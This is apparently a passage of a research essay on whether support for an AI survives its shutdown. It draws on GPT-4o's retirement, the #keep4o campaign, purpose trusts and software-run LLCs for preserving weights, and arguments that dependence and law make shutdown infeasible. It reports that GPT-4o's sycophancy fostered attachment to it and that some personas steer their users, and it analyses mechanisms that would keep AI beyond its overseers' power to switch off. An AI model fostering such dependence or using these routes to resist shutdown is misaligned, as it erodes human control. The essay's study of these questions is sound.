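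The February retirement came with about two weeks' notice. In Wu's data, posting rose quickly after the announcement, peaked around the retirement at its highest level in the eight months studied, and then gradually declined. This is evidence that two weeks is not enough, but only weak evidence against notice in general, because the August loss lasted only days, whereas this one was meant to be permanent, and by February a movement already existed. Altman had also promised plenty of notice, so campaigners treated two weeks as a broken promise. They used the time to threaten a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 13 February unless OpenAI met their demands by the end of the previous day. This would have been harder to arrange without an announced retirement date.

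The experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* suggest that users' reactions to a retirement notice depend on whether they believe it. People should find it easier to accept the loss when everyone expects the date to hold. But if the company has backed down before, users may see the date only as a deadline for making it back down again.

Continued API access should weaken protest by giving the most determined users another way to use the model. GPT-4o is a poor test of this because OpenAI removed the API version that matched the model in ChatGPT on 17 February, four days after removing the model from the app. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version left was from November 2024, so users who set up API access might have found an earlier GPT-4o than the one they missed. The closest thing to a real test of an alternative is De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with imagined updates,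 in which the option of going back to the old companion reduced expected mourning but did not eliminate it. However, the researchers asked about mourning, and people can mourn less and still be just as angry.

A company could learn more by randomly giving users either two weeks' or six months' notice of the same model's retirement, then comparing how many in each group complained, cancelled or were still asking for the model a year later. The groups would affect each other, since users with six months left would see the others' protests, but even this imperfect comparison would be better than the existing evidence.

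### Martyrs and angry customers

The strong version of the view is that shutting down an AI wins it new supporters, including people who took no interest while it was running, somewhat as a martyr's death does for the martyr's cause. A simpler version is that removing a popular product angers its customers, who for a while look much like a movement.

Most of what the campaigners asked for fits the plainer version. The #keep4o movement wanted the model back in the app, a signed apology, and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, into whether OpenAI had used false promises to sell subscriptions. In Wu's collection, 12% of the posts with demands made general claims about rights and welfare. That category combines the rights of users with those of AIs, so at most 12% asked for anything on the AI's behalf. But the campaigners were unusual customers,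 since only 1% of the posts with demands sought compensation or similar redress. The movement's call to release GPT-4o's weights into the "public commons" also goes beyond consumer complaint, because the release would benefit people who had never paid for the model.

Users kept posting all autumn even though OpenAI had restored the product in August, which is hard to explain if they only wanted it back. But OpenAI had also given them new reasons to complain. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked, and Wu's data show renewed activity around such changes. The continued posting looks more like an ongoing customer dispute than devotion strengthened by loss.

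The two versions predict different things a year after a shutdown. If people come to see the AI as a martyr, some active supporters should be people who never used it, the anniversary should bring in new ones, and a better chatbot from a rival should make little difference. If the shutdown mainly leaves customers angry, there should be few newcomers, and numbers should fall fastest among those who have found a substitute they like. The remaining members should talk more about the company's latest decisions and less about the model, and many of them should drop out after an apology or a refund.

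The first anniversary of GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT is 13 February 2027, about a month after its reported removal from the API. Protest will probably rise that winter whichever version of the view is right, because people who still use the model through the API will have just lost it. Counting posts would therefore do little to distinguish the two versions. It would be more useful to ask the people posting whether they had ever used GPT-4o and what they use now.

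## The view that what survives belongs to people and not to the AI

A third view accepts that an AI's following can last for years after the AI stops running, but denies that the following still belongs to the AI. If thousands of people were still campaigning for GPT-4o in 2030, years after OpenAI stopped running it, they would be choosing their own demands and spending their own money, and GPT-4o could not correct them if they misunderstood it. This version of the view is a reconstruction from the sociology of organisations and the law of trusts and companies.

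### The control argument

The argument has two premises:

1. Support gives an AI power only if the AI can direct it.
2. An AI that nobody is running cannot direct anything.

Support therefore gives a switched-off AI no power. Only people are left to decide what the movement asks for and when to compromise, so what survives is a human movement with human aims.

The second premise applies only once the model has stopped running everywhere. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a campaigner with API access could still ask it what the campaign should do next. This would be weak direction, since the model answers each person separately and could hardly coordinate them. Observers disagree about whether some personas, which critics call "parasitic", steer their users while running. The premise is hard to deny once the weights are in storage and nobody else has a copy.

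The first premise is more doubtful. It is true of power, but someone can benefit from support without directing it. A baby who inherits a house can't manage it, but the guardian has to look after it for the baby's sake. Likewise, a campaign might get an AI switched back on without the AI taking any part in it. So the argument shows at most that the AI loses control of its following, even though that following could still be useful to it.

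The German sociologist Max Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, counts people as obeying when they act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its content. Supporters who receive no commands obey nobody in this sense. But the command can be of any age under this definition. A soldier who holds a bridge because of an order is still obeying, even if the officer who gave it has since died.

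### The supporters' reasons

Supporters could instead accept the conclusion because the movement was always theirs. Most of the demands in the posts Wu collected were for access to GPT-4o or for OpenAI to answer for its conduct. People who think a company should not withdraw a paid service without asking have an opinion about companies. Those who think AIs may be able to suffer have a moral view about AIs, but they no more belong to the AI than opponents of factory farming belong to the hens. Describing campaigners as an AI's asset would deny that they can think for themselves.

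Supporters' convictions can be their own even if they got them from the AI, since people often get involved in causes because somebody recruits them. Banton and Sills, in *Voluntary Associations*, cite considerable evidence that most people join an association only after someone urges or invites them to. If a woman collects for a charity because her neighbour asked her to, her support does not belong to the neighbour. It seems to matter more whether supporters would keep their conviction after learning how they came by it. If a man discovers that a chatbot flattered him into joining a campaign and still thinks the campaign is right, the cause is his own, but if he quits immediately, it probably wasn't.

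Supporters' behaviour is also evidence for this view. GPT-4o wrote a eulogy for itself, but the campaigners did not treat it as a reason to let the model go, so they were evidently not waiting for its instructions. The supporters' account fits the Soulmate user who held a farewell ritual much less well, because she was carrying out her companion's stated wish.

### From devotion to offices

Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority. Legal authority rests on rules, traditional authority on long-standing custom, and *charismatic* authority on devotion to one individual whom followers regard as exceptionally holy, heroic or exemplary. *Routinization*, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, explains that charismatic authority cannot directly survive the loss of the leader because it depends on a personal relationship. To continue, the group needs an orderly way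 to settle who is in charge.

Weber called this change *routinisation*. In a passage quoted in the reference entry *Charisma, Routinization of*, he writes that charismatic relationships must become "either traditionalized or rationalized, or a combination of both". On the traditional path somebody inherits the leader's charisma, while on the rational path offices replace the leader. Weber describes an office as a post with written rules, defined powers and a place in a hierarchy. In the pure case, the holder earns a fixed salary, qualifies by training and does not own the organisation's property. Members who obey an official are obeying the rules and owe nothing to the official as an individual.

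If a group founded out of love for a chatbot companion took the second path, it would appoint a director, pay her a salary and judge her by whether she kept to the bylaws. She might never have spoken to the companion, and in time the same could be true of the whole staff. The control argument predicts roughly this outcome.

However, the theory fits chatbots only loosely. Unlike a charismatic leader, who commands followers, GPT-4o took commands from ChatGPT's users. Many users also had a companion of their own, so there was never a single leader for an office to replace. Routinisation is also a problem for the control argument, because staff who obey written rules can obey rules written for the AI's benefit.

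### The March of Dimes after polio

An organisation can drift from its purpose even if it has written rules. Banton and Sills describe two forms of this goal drift. In *goal displacement*, staff come to treat procedures as ends in themselves, or leaders care more about keeping their positions than about the cause. In *goal succession*, a term from the sociologist Peter Blau, an organisation that has achieved its aims adopts new ones to keep its members motivated and justify its existence. David Sills, who wrote the sociological half of that article, had studied an organisation on the verge of goal succession in his book *The Volunteers* (1957).

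President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to fight polio, and put his friend Basil O'Connor in charge. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how it grew to 3,100 county chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts, for research and patient care. Its fundraising campaign was called the March of Dimes. In 1951 Jonas Salk, a foundation grantee, began developing a vaccine. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He later hired Melvin Glasser to work out what the foundation should do next.

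Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and of the foundation's own volunteers, then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people in every region and social class, because the foundation depended on small gifts. The leaders rejected geriatrics partly because they thought it would not interest the chapters, and were wary of mental illness partly because they doubted they could give volunteers meaningful work. The foundation was now choosing a purpose to suit the volunteers and fundraising it had built up for an earlier one.

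Sills expected the change to succeed. He argued that the volunteers had already turned the foundation "into something other than a special purpose association", and he was eventually proved right. But he may not have been a detached observer. According to *The Volunteers*, a review of his book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the two bodies that Glasser had commissioned, Gallup's institute and a research bureau at Columbia University where Sills worked, supported his study.

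The change went badly at first. In July 1958, three years after the announcement that Salk's vaccine worked, O'Connor said the foundation would add arthritis, birth defects and other problems to its work on polio. Donations, which had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, kept falling. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent. The next year O'Connor stopped paying for polio patients' care, although he had promised to continue, and more volunteers left than the foundation had expected. Donations did not rise again until 1965, after the foundation had given up arthritis to concentrate on birth defects, and they did not regain their 1954 level until the 1980s. Today, March of Dimes' *Our mission* describes the organization's concern as maternal and infant health.

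People who cared only about polio had the strongest reason to leave, so those who stayed were probably more willing to work for something else. An AI's following could change in the same way without anyone intending it. If users who want one particular companion back give up first, the remaining supporters will be those who care about AI rights or consumer rights in general, though the campaign might keep its name.

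The comparison is imperfect because the foundation had achieved its aim. A campaign to save a model would be in a worse position once the owner had deleted the model, because its aim would be impossible. A closer match may be the Townsend Organization, which campaigned during the Depression for government pensions for the old. As prosperity returned and private pensions spread, it turned to recreation for the elderly and retail sales to survive, and its membership fell sharply. Banton and Sills warn that a few such cases can't establish when organisations adapt and when they fail.

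### Instructions left in advance

The strongest reply to the control argument is that direction can come before the shutdown. An executor distributes a dead woman's property as her will requires, though she can no longer direct anyone. Similarly, somebody could write an AI's aim into a charter, a statute or a religious doctrine, and other people could carry it out without anyone directing them.

It may be unclear whether the surviving aim is the AI's or a person's. An AI cannot make a legally valid will, so a human has to write the instructions and provide the money. That person may record what the AI said it wanted or what he wishes it had wanted, and nobody can check with the AI after it is shut down. Even an accurate record may not help much if the AI told different users different things.

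The law offers ways of doing this. In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for somebody else's benefit. An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court if the trustee misuses the money, and an AI can't be one because it has no legal personality. The alternative is a *purpose trust*, which exists to get something done and need not benefit any particular person. English courts generally uphold these only if the purpose is charitable, in which case a public official can enforce the trust. They also allow a few old exceptions, such as trusts for the upkeep of a grave.

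American law is often more permissive. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose to run for up to 21 years. The founder can name someone to enforce the trust, and a court can do so if the founder doesn't. A court can also remove money from the trust if it decides the trust has more than its purpose requires. Some states, including Delaware, allow such trusts to last much longer.

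A supporter in one of these states could therefore leave money to keep a copy of a model's weights. If storage costs $c$ a year and the money earns a return of $r$ after inflation, an endowment of $c/r$ will pay for storage indefinitely. With storage at $250 a year and a 3% return, the endowment would be about $8,300. The polio foundation needed millions of donors every year and had to find a cause they would pay for. A trust that starts with enough money has no donors to please, so it avoids one of the main pressures towards goal drift.

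But a trustee can preserve only the files it has. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, so a trust for GPT-4o could do nothing unless the company agreed to cooperate or a law compelled it to. A trust would be much easier for a model with public weights, though such a model needs it less because many people may already have copies.

### Companies that software controls

Trustees are people, and they can neglect their duties. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed a legal entity with no people in it at all. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested using a limited liability company, or LLC. This is an American form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its internal government largely as they like in a contract called an operating agreement. In outline, the method has three steps:

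1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The operating agreement provides that the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving a company that has no members and is run by software.

According to *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019), a program could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued through such a company. The program would not be a legal person, but in practice it would come close to being one.

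An AI that controlled a company in this way would still lose control when switched off, leaving nobody to make the company's decisions. A much simpler program would be more useful to the AI's supporters. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, notes that the technique works regardless of how intelligent the software is. A few lines of code that paid a storage bill every month could keep running after the AI had gone. The code would have no motives that could change, but it also couldn't respond if the storage firm went bankrupt.

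It is uncertain whether courts would allow this. Many state statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days, so the method depends on whether the operating agreement can override that rule. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, which examines the idea under Swiss law, Häusermann presents Bayern's claim as one about certain US states. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects all the objections he considers from critics who expect courts to find some way to block such companies. These critics argue that his reading departs too far from legal experience, that judges will fear a robot takeover, or that the law exists to promote the rights of humans.

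Some other scholars accept Bayern's reading. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, in a passage reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, writes that Bayern has shown how anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern acknowledges that everything in law is open to dispute, but he thinks regulators would struggle to prevent such companies because organisers can choose among many jurisdictions and methods. Until a court rules on a company with no members, a purpose trust looks like the safer choice for anyone who wants to preserve a model.

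### Open-ended causes and narrow mandates

The control argument holds for open-ended causes. The officers of an organisation set up to "promote the welfare of AI" have to decide every year what welfare is, which systems have any, and which compromises to accept, so they control what it does. Requiring them to do what a particular AI would have wanted would not help much, because they would have to decide what that was. When O'Connor relaunched the polio foundation in 1958, he described it as a "flexible force" in health, which ruled out very little.

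The argument fails for narrow, written mandates such as "preserve this model". Suppose a trust deed requires the trustee to keep two copies of the model's files in different countries and to check every year that they have not changed. A trustee with no feelings about the AI can do this, and a court can order a reluctant trustee to do it. A computer can compare the files with the originals, so the trustee's own aims can have little effect on the result. If the AI wanted to be preserved, the trustee is carrying out its wish, even though the AI is not directing the work.

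Even this deed would leave some questions open. The machines that can run the files may become obsolete, and the deed does not say whether the trustee must pay to adapt the model to new ones. Somebody may ask for a copy to run. The founder can try to anticipate such cases, but over several decades a trustee or a judge will probably have to settle one he missed.

A narrow mandate also gives the AI very little power. A trust that stores files cannot negotiate with a company, support a candidate for office, or adopt a better plan if storage turns out to be a mistake. It would need people with discretion to do any of that, and they might use that discretion for their own aims.

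Laws can fall between the two extremes. If a legislature set up the review panel that UFAIR wants, the panel's members would decide each case and might approve every deactivation. A flat ban on deleting a model's weights would leave them much less to decide.

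## The view that dependence and law remove the option before anyone uses it

A law against deactivating an AI applies while the AI is still running, so it can prevent the shutdown whose consequences the other views dispute. According to a fourth view, shutdown will normally be prevented, because by the time anyone wants to switch an AI off, too many people and institutions will have reasons to refuse. What the AI's supporters would have done afterwards will then hardly matter. Several researchers argue something like this about AI as a whole, but applying it to the supporters of one particular AI is a reconstruction.

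### The option to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that later want to restrict AI will still be able to. He says they keep this option if, on coming to believe that further development of the most advanced AI posed unacceptable risks, they could impose sufficient restrictions. The definition concerns what governments could do, so they might lose the option years before they wanted to use it.

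He mostly has in mind restrictions on training new models. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, limit research that would make the ban ineffective, and check that other countries were doing the same. He lists 15 ways this could become unworkable. Some are technical, such as chips spreading too widely to track or better algorithms making dangerous models cheap to train, and others are political. In his own judgement, five of the 15 would be almost impossible to reverse, six would be difficult to reverse, and four would be reversible.

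"Societal dependence and public support" is one of the difficult problems. As AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraint grow, and investors build data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. People may also come to favour AI development because it takes over dangerous work, contributes to medical breakthroughs, or provides them with companions. Barnett thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate downsides of stopping, but a government could still face popular opposition. He treats the political influence of AI companies as a separate, reversible problem, though he expects each problem to worsen the other.

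To reduce the opposition, Barnett suggests letting people keep using existing systems. If a government forbids the training of more powerful models, someone who talks to a chatbot every evening can still do so, and a firm can keep the software it relies on. This should make restraint easier to accept, but it does so by sparing the AIs that people already support. A government could therefore keep the option Barnett cares about and still be unable to switch off any AI in wide use.

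The concession also depends on existing systems being safe enough to leave running, so it is least likely to be available when a shutdown is most urgent. Barnett writes that if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how companies trained it, even on small clusters of chips. If they did not trust the monitoring, they might have to power the chips down, and everyone who depended on the models running on those chips would lose access to them.

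### How loss of influence spreads

Barnett assumes that somebody with the power to restrain AI will want to use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people would keep that power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they cannot function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, people would lose influence in several places at once:

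1. Firms replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. Workers can no longer threaten to strike, and with less income they have less power as consumers.
2. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on lobbying, advertising and media, which shifts both policy and public opinion in favour of more AI.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to keep citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue.
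4. AI takes over work in the police, the army and the civil service, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse an order.
5. People get more of their news, advice and company from AI. This affects how they vote and what they buy, which makes it easier for firms to replace more workers.

Fixing one part of this process can weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people have an income, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

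None of this requires anyone to be fond of an AI, or any AI to seek power. But Kulveit and colleagues mention one process that involves something like a following. Some people are already trying to reduce the stigma of romantic or otherwise intense relationships with AI. If they succeed, other users will find it easier to admit to such a relationship, and politicians may find it harder to propose taking it away.

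The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every kind of work. Some of the steps have precedents, such as the tobacco industry's use of its money to influence governments and public attitudes, but no society has yet gone through the whole sequence. The argument also concerns AI as a whole, so one company could withdraw one model at any stage without interrupting the process, as long as its customers moved to another model.

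### How Social Security gained its defenders

Law can protect an AI more directly, and a law may become harder to repeal once people benefit from it. Political scientists call this policy feedback and have studied it mainly in pensions and welfare. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on how government programmes give people both a reason and the means to be politically active. For example, after American legislators made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand more.

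Social Security, the American public pension, is a well-studied case. Congress created it in 1935, and at first it paid small sums to a minority of retired people. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* reports that older people were then the least politically active age group. By the 1970s the programme covered nearly all of them and kept most out of poverty. It gave them time and money for politics, and a personal stake in what the government did. It also made "senior citizens" a recognisable group that parties and lobbyists could appeal to. By the early 1980s they voted, donated and contacted officials more than younger people did.

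In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for people who retired early and to delay cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposals soon failed. Campbell finds that when Social Security is at issue, older people on low and middle incomes are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate and write to their representatives, although richer Americans usually take more part in politics. Older people might have become more active for other reasons, such as better education, but education does not explain this pattern. Those on low and middle incomes get a larger share of their income from the programme, so the benefit itself seems to motivate them.

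Pensions are hard to abolish for another reason, which Pierson calls the "double-payment problem". Today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If the government replaced the system with private savings, one generation would have to pay for its parents' retirement and save for its own. If each cost 10% of wages, that generation would pay 20%. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind when Margaret Thatcher came to power, and she was able to move much of its pension provision to the private sector. Pierson thought the problem made any large privatisation unthinkable in the United States. George W. Bush attempted it two decades after Reagan's cuts and failed, so it may be more accurate to call it very difficult.

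An agency that had replaced its clerks with an AI would face a milder version of this problem. It would have to keep paying for the AI while it hired and trained people to take over, and the longer it had relied on the AI, the fewer staff would remember how to do the work. But it could probably switch back in a few years, whereas a pension system's commitments last for decades.

This kind of lock-in is easy to overlook because it produces little conflict. Pierson points out that once an alternative no longer seems feasible, people stop arguing about it. The number of people campaigning for an AI can therefore be a misleading measure of how hard it is to withdraw. An AI that ran a country's payroll might have no admirers and still be much harder to withdraw than GPT-4o, whose supporters posted tens of thousands of messages.

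Policy feedback can also weaken a programme. New rules on business in the early 1970s led American companies in many industries to organise against regulation, and a law protecting AIs might also create determined opponents. Pierson warned that researchers had collected persuasive examples of feedback without finding out how common it was.

Feedback is also less likely for a law against deactivating an AI than for Social Security, because the law's main beneficiary would be the AI, which can't vote as pensioners can. To gain defenders as pensions did, the law would have to give something to people, such as jobs for inspectors or contracts for the firms that store the models. A right of access for users would probably attract more defenders than a right to exist for the AI, because each user would have something to lose.

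### Need, affection and legal duty

Barnett puts dependence and public support under one heading, but a hospital that would have to close wards without an AI is in a different position from a user who would miss it. An owner deciding whether to switch an AI off has to weigh several costs against the expected benefit. Let $R$ be the harm that switching it off would avoid. As in the earlier comparison of protest with leaving, $V$ is what the AI's service is worth and $S$ is what the best substitute is worth, but here the cost of changing over, $K$, is separate. Let $U$ be the cost that attached users can impose by cancelling subscriptions, protesting or voting, and $L$ the cost of breaking or repealing any law that protects the AI. The owner has reason to switch it off only if

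$$R > (V - S) + K + U + L$$

On the fourth view, the right-hand side will grow as an AI spreads, until no plausible $R$ exceeds it. A company may refuse even before then, because it bears most of the costs while most of the harm may fall on other people.

The first two terms measure need, while $U$ comes from affection and $L$ from legal duty. Suppose a replacement did everything the AI does equally well, and switching to it took no money or effort. The hospital would accept the replacement because it only needs the work done. The attached user would still object, as would an official whose duty was to preserve that particular AI. Need therefore helps an AI stay on but is not support for the AI itself, whereas affection and legal duty can both be directed at it.

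| Reason for refusing | If a perfect replacement exists | After the AI has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the service | Disappears | Lasts until people find a substitute or learn to manage without |
| Affection for the AI | Remains | Fades where it depends on contact, but convictions and organisations may last |
| Legal duty to keep the AI | Remains | Lasts if the law also requires storage or restoration and somebody enforces it |

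A person can have both reasons, as did the GPT-4o users who felt a bond with the model and also relied on it for work. Someone who protests for both reasons may stop needing the model within weeks of the shutdown, after finding a new tool for work, but still feel the bond.

A contract that promises customers uninterrupted service reflects a need for the service, not for a particular model, because any adequate system would satisfy it. A statute that forbids deactivating a named model, however, protects that model. If the owner switched it off anyway, a court might order the owner to restart it, so the duty could outlast the shutdown. If the owner had also deleted every copy of the weights, the court could only impose a penalty. How long such a law would stay in force depends on who has the power to repeal it and how much they want to.

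An AI that no law protects can also stay on because nobody has clear authority to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. He also had two language models classify reports of harm caused by AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. In cases of economic and societal harm where someone could have stopped it, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional. These figures suggest that a system with no supporters can keep running for lack of a rule, though they do not show that anyone refused to act out of dependence or affection.

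### Whether a rival can take over the work

If people need only the service an AI provides, they should be willing to give up that AI when another can provide it. A recent case shows that a government can at least remove a leading model from use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic objected but complied. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard.

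This withdrawal was a weak test of the fourth view, though. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and only a small group had access to Mythos 5, so few people can have reorganised their work around either. Anthropic argued at the time that its models shouldn't be singled out because other public models had comparable abilities. If so, those alternatives would also have made the withdrawal easier for users. To test the view properly, a government would have to withdraw a model that thousands of firms had relied on for years.

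Even then, a rival would help only if it could keep running. Customers can switch to another company's model if the shutdown is due to a fault in one model. But if the reason applies to every model above a certain level of ability, all the close substitutes are shut down too, leaving only older software and human staff. Products from different companies may also run on the same underlying model and fail together. Competition makes it easier to switch off any one AI, but does little to reduce people's dependence on AI in general. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that dependence protects a particular AI, but largely fails against Barnett and Kulveit, who write about AI as a whole.

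Affection is harder to transfer to a rival, at least at first, because an attached user wants a particular character. But the number of people who feel it may be small. In GPT-4o's case, $U$ was low enough for OpenAI to go ahead despite the protests.

### When the public turns against AI

The growth of AI may also produce opponents faster than supporters. Barnett expects that job losses and the misuse of AI could offset public support for it, and recent American polls suggest opinion is already unfavourable. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults considered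 it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Those questions were about AI in general, and people may favour restraint in general while objecting to losing something they use. A poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about both. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

| View of AI | Good | Bad | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
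|---|---|---|---|---|
| For society | 42% | 57% | 2% | 17% |
| For you personally | 50% | 49% | 3% | 15% |

People are somewhat more positive about AI's effect on themselves than on society, as the fourth view implies, but the gap is only eight percentage points. Five times as many people call AI extremely bad for them as call it extremely good, so a politician who proposed switching an AI off today might hear more from people who wanted it gone than from people who would miss it. In the same poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

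These polls do not show that the public would accept a shutdown. Neither included a question about giving up a system people used every day, and 62% in the second poll saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People can resent depending on a system and still be unable to do without it. In the inequality, bad experiences with AI raise $R$ and may lower $U$, but they do not change $V - S$ or $K$. Pensioners won in 1981 partly because they wrote to Congress in large numbers, and an intense minority that depended on an AI could do the same.

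The timing of a backlash matters too. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers have the most leverage before AI replaces them, while employers still need them and governments still need the tax on their wages. Large job losses might therefore turn the public against AI just as the public became easier to ignore. A backlash provoked by accidents or by fear of unemployment could come earlier, while voters and workers could still act on it.

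## What happened to GPT-4o's following after its retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, then removed it again in February 2026 and did not bring it back. These removals are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether support outlasts an AI, but a rough one, because OpenAI closed off access in stages and some people could still use the model as of December 2026.

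### How access ended

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count the longest run of any model since the original one. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, users flooded Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to ITHome (2026), he soon agreed to let Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o again and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models. The reversal took 48 hours according to the #keep4o movement and five days according to Clubic.

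After OpenAI confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT was rerouting sensitive conversations, users started a new petition asking the company to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. According to the movement, Altman said on 29 October that there were "no plans to sunset 4o". A month later, OpenAI told developers that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT would end in mid-February. Developers had about eleven weeks' warning, while ChatGPT users were told on 29 January and had 15 days.

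The table shows who could still use the text model after each step. The dates come from Wu, ITHome, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and the company's list of API retirements.

| Date | Who could still use GPT-4o afterwards |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Mainly developers, through the API |
| A few days later | Developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers |
| 13 February 2026 | Developers, and business and education customers inside custom versions of ChatGPT |
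| 17 February 2026 | The same groups, but developers lost the version closest to ChatGPT's |
| 3 April 2026 | Developers only |
| 23 October 2026 | Developers, on two versions from August and November 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Perhaps customers who pay for dedicated capacity |

OpenAI's deprecations page confirms the January date and shows that the company announced it on 14 October. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. The blog Digital Matters noted that OpenAI had given only three months' notice and no reason. The date had not changed by 4 December, when the blog published *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Some developers may be able to pay for their own capacity after a model is shut down, so the January shutdown might not cut off everyone.

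The August reversal supports the view that dependence can prevent a shutdown, because complaints from people who used GPT-4o made OpenAI back down within a week. The February removal counts against it. If dependence had kept growing, the model should have been harder to remove six months later, but by OpenAI's account nearly all use had moved to newer models. OpenAI had encouraged the move by adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm to those models in response to complaints from GPT-4o's users. According to the petition *Save GPT-4o*, ChatGPT had also been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and they had to switch back by hand. A company that controls the default can apparently reduce dependence on a model before removing it.

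GPT-4o's retirement is a poor test of whether support fades without contact, because there is no date after which its supporters could no longer talk to it. They all had other models to turn to as well, so a person who stopped campaigning might have lost the attachment over time or replaced GPT-4o with another model. There was also no comparison group of similar users who kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much support would have faded anyway.

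### The campaign on X

Wu's study is the only one that follows the campaign from the first removal past the second. Wu, an independent researcher, examined 61,846 original posts, excluding replies, reposts and quotations. The posts average about ten per account, and at least one appeared on all but two of the 243 days from August 2025 to March 2026.

Surprisingly, posting peaked higher around 13 February than in August. In August GPT-4o had just been the default for everyone who used ChatGPT, whereas by February, according to OpenAI, only one user in a thousand chose it on a given day. If protest depended only on how many people were losing something they used, the second removal should have caused much less of it.

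The higher February peak in hashtag posts is the best evidence in Wu's data that switching an AI off strengthens its following. By February the campaign had a name, a list of grievances and six months' practice, and the August reversal had shown that protest could work. However, the peaks count posts, not people. The hashtag was new in August, so many of the people who complained then would not have used it, and a smaller group of experienced campaigners may have posted more often in February. Wu could test this by publishing how many different accounts posted each week.

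The number of posts fell gradually after the February peak. This is weak evidence that support fades, because protest about almost anything declines after the event that set it off. A better test would compare March 2026 with a quiet stretch of the previous autumn, when subscribers still had the model. If fewer accounts were posting in March, the removal probably weakened the active following, and if more were, it probably strengthened it for at least a few weeks. Wu shows daily posts only in a graph and gives no monthly figures.

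The data also stop 46 days after the removal, which Wu acknowledges is too short to show how people adapted or moved to other models. Nobody seems to have published a count of posts or active accounts for any month since March. The campaign claims more than a million posts in total, sixteen times as many as Wu found. That number may include replies and reposts, but it deserves little weight because the campaign does not explain how it counted them.

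VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, saw the movement itself as evidence of a problem with GPT-4o, which had catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. That may explain how some of them became attached, but it explains less well what they did in February. The movement claims that OpenAI had by then instructed GPT-4o to present the change to a newer model as positive and beneficial. If so, campaigners were ignoring GPT-4o's responses about its own retirement, which suggests, as the third view holds, that the campaign was theirs rather than GPT-4o's.

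### What supporters wrote

Wu used GPT-4o mini to assign one main theme to each of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 15% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and another 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Organising the campaign accounted for 11%, users' rights and AI governance for 10%, the model's special qualities for 9%, changes to how GPT-4o behaved for 8%, and how OpenAI handled the transition for 7%. Another 23% fitted none of the themes.

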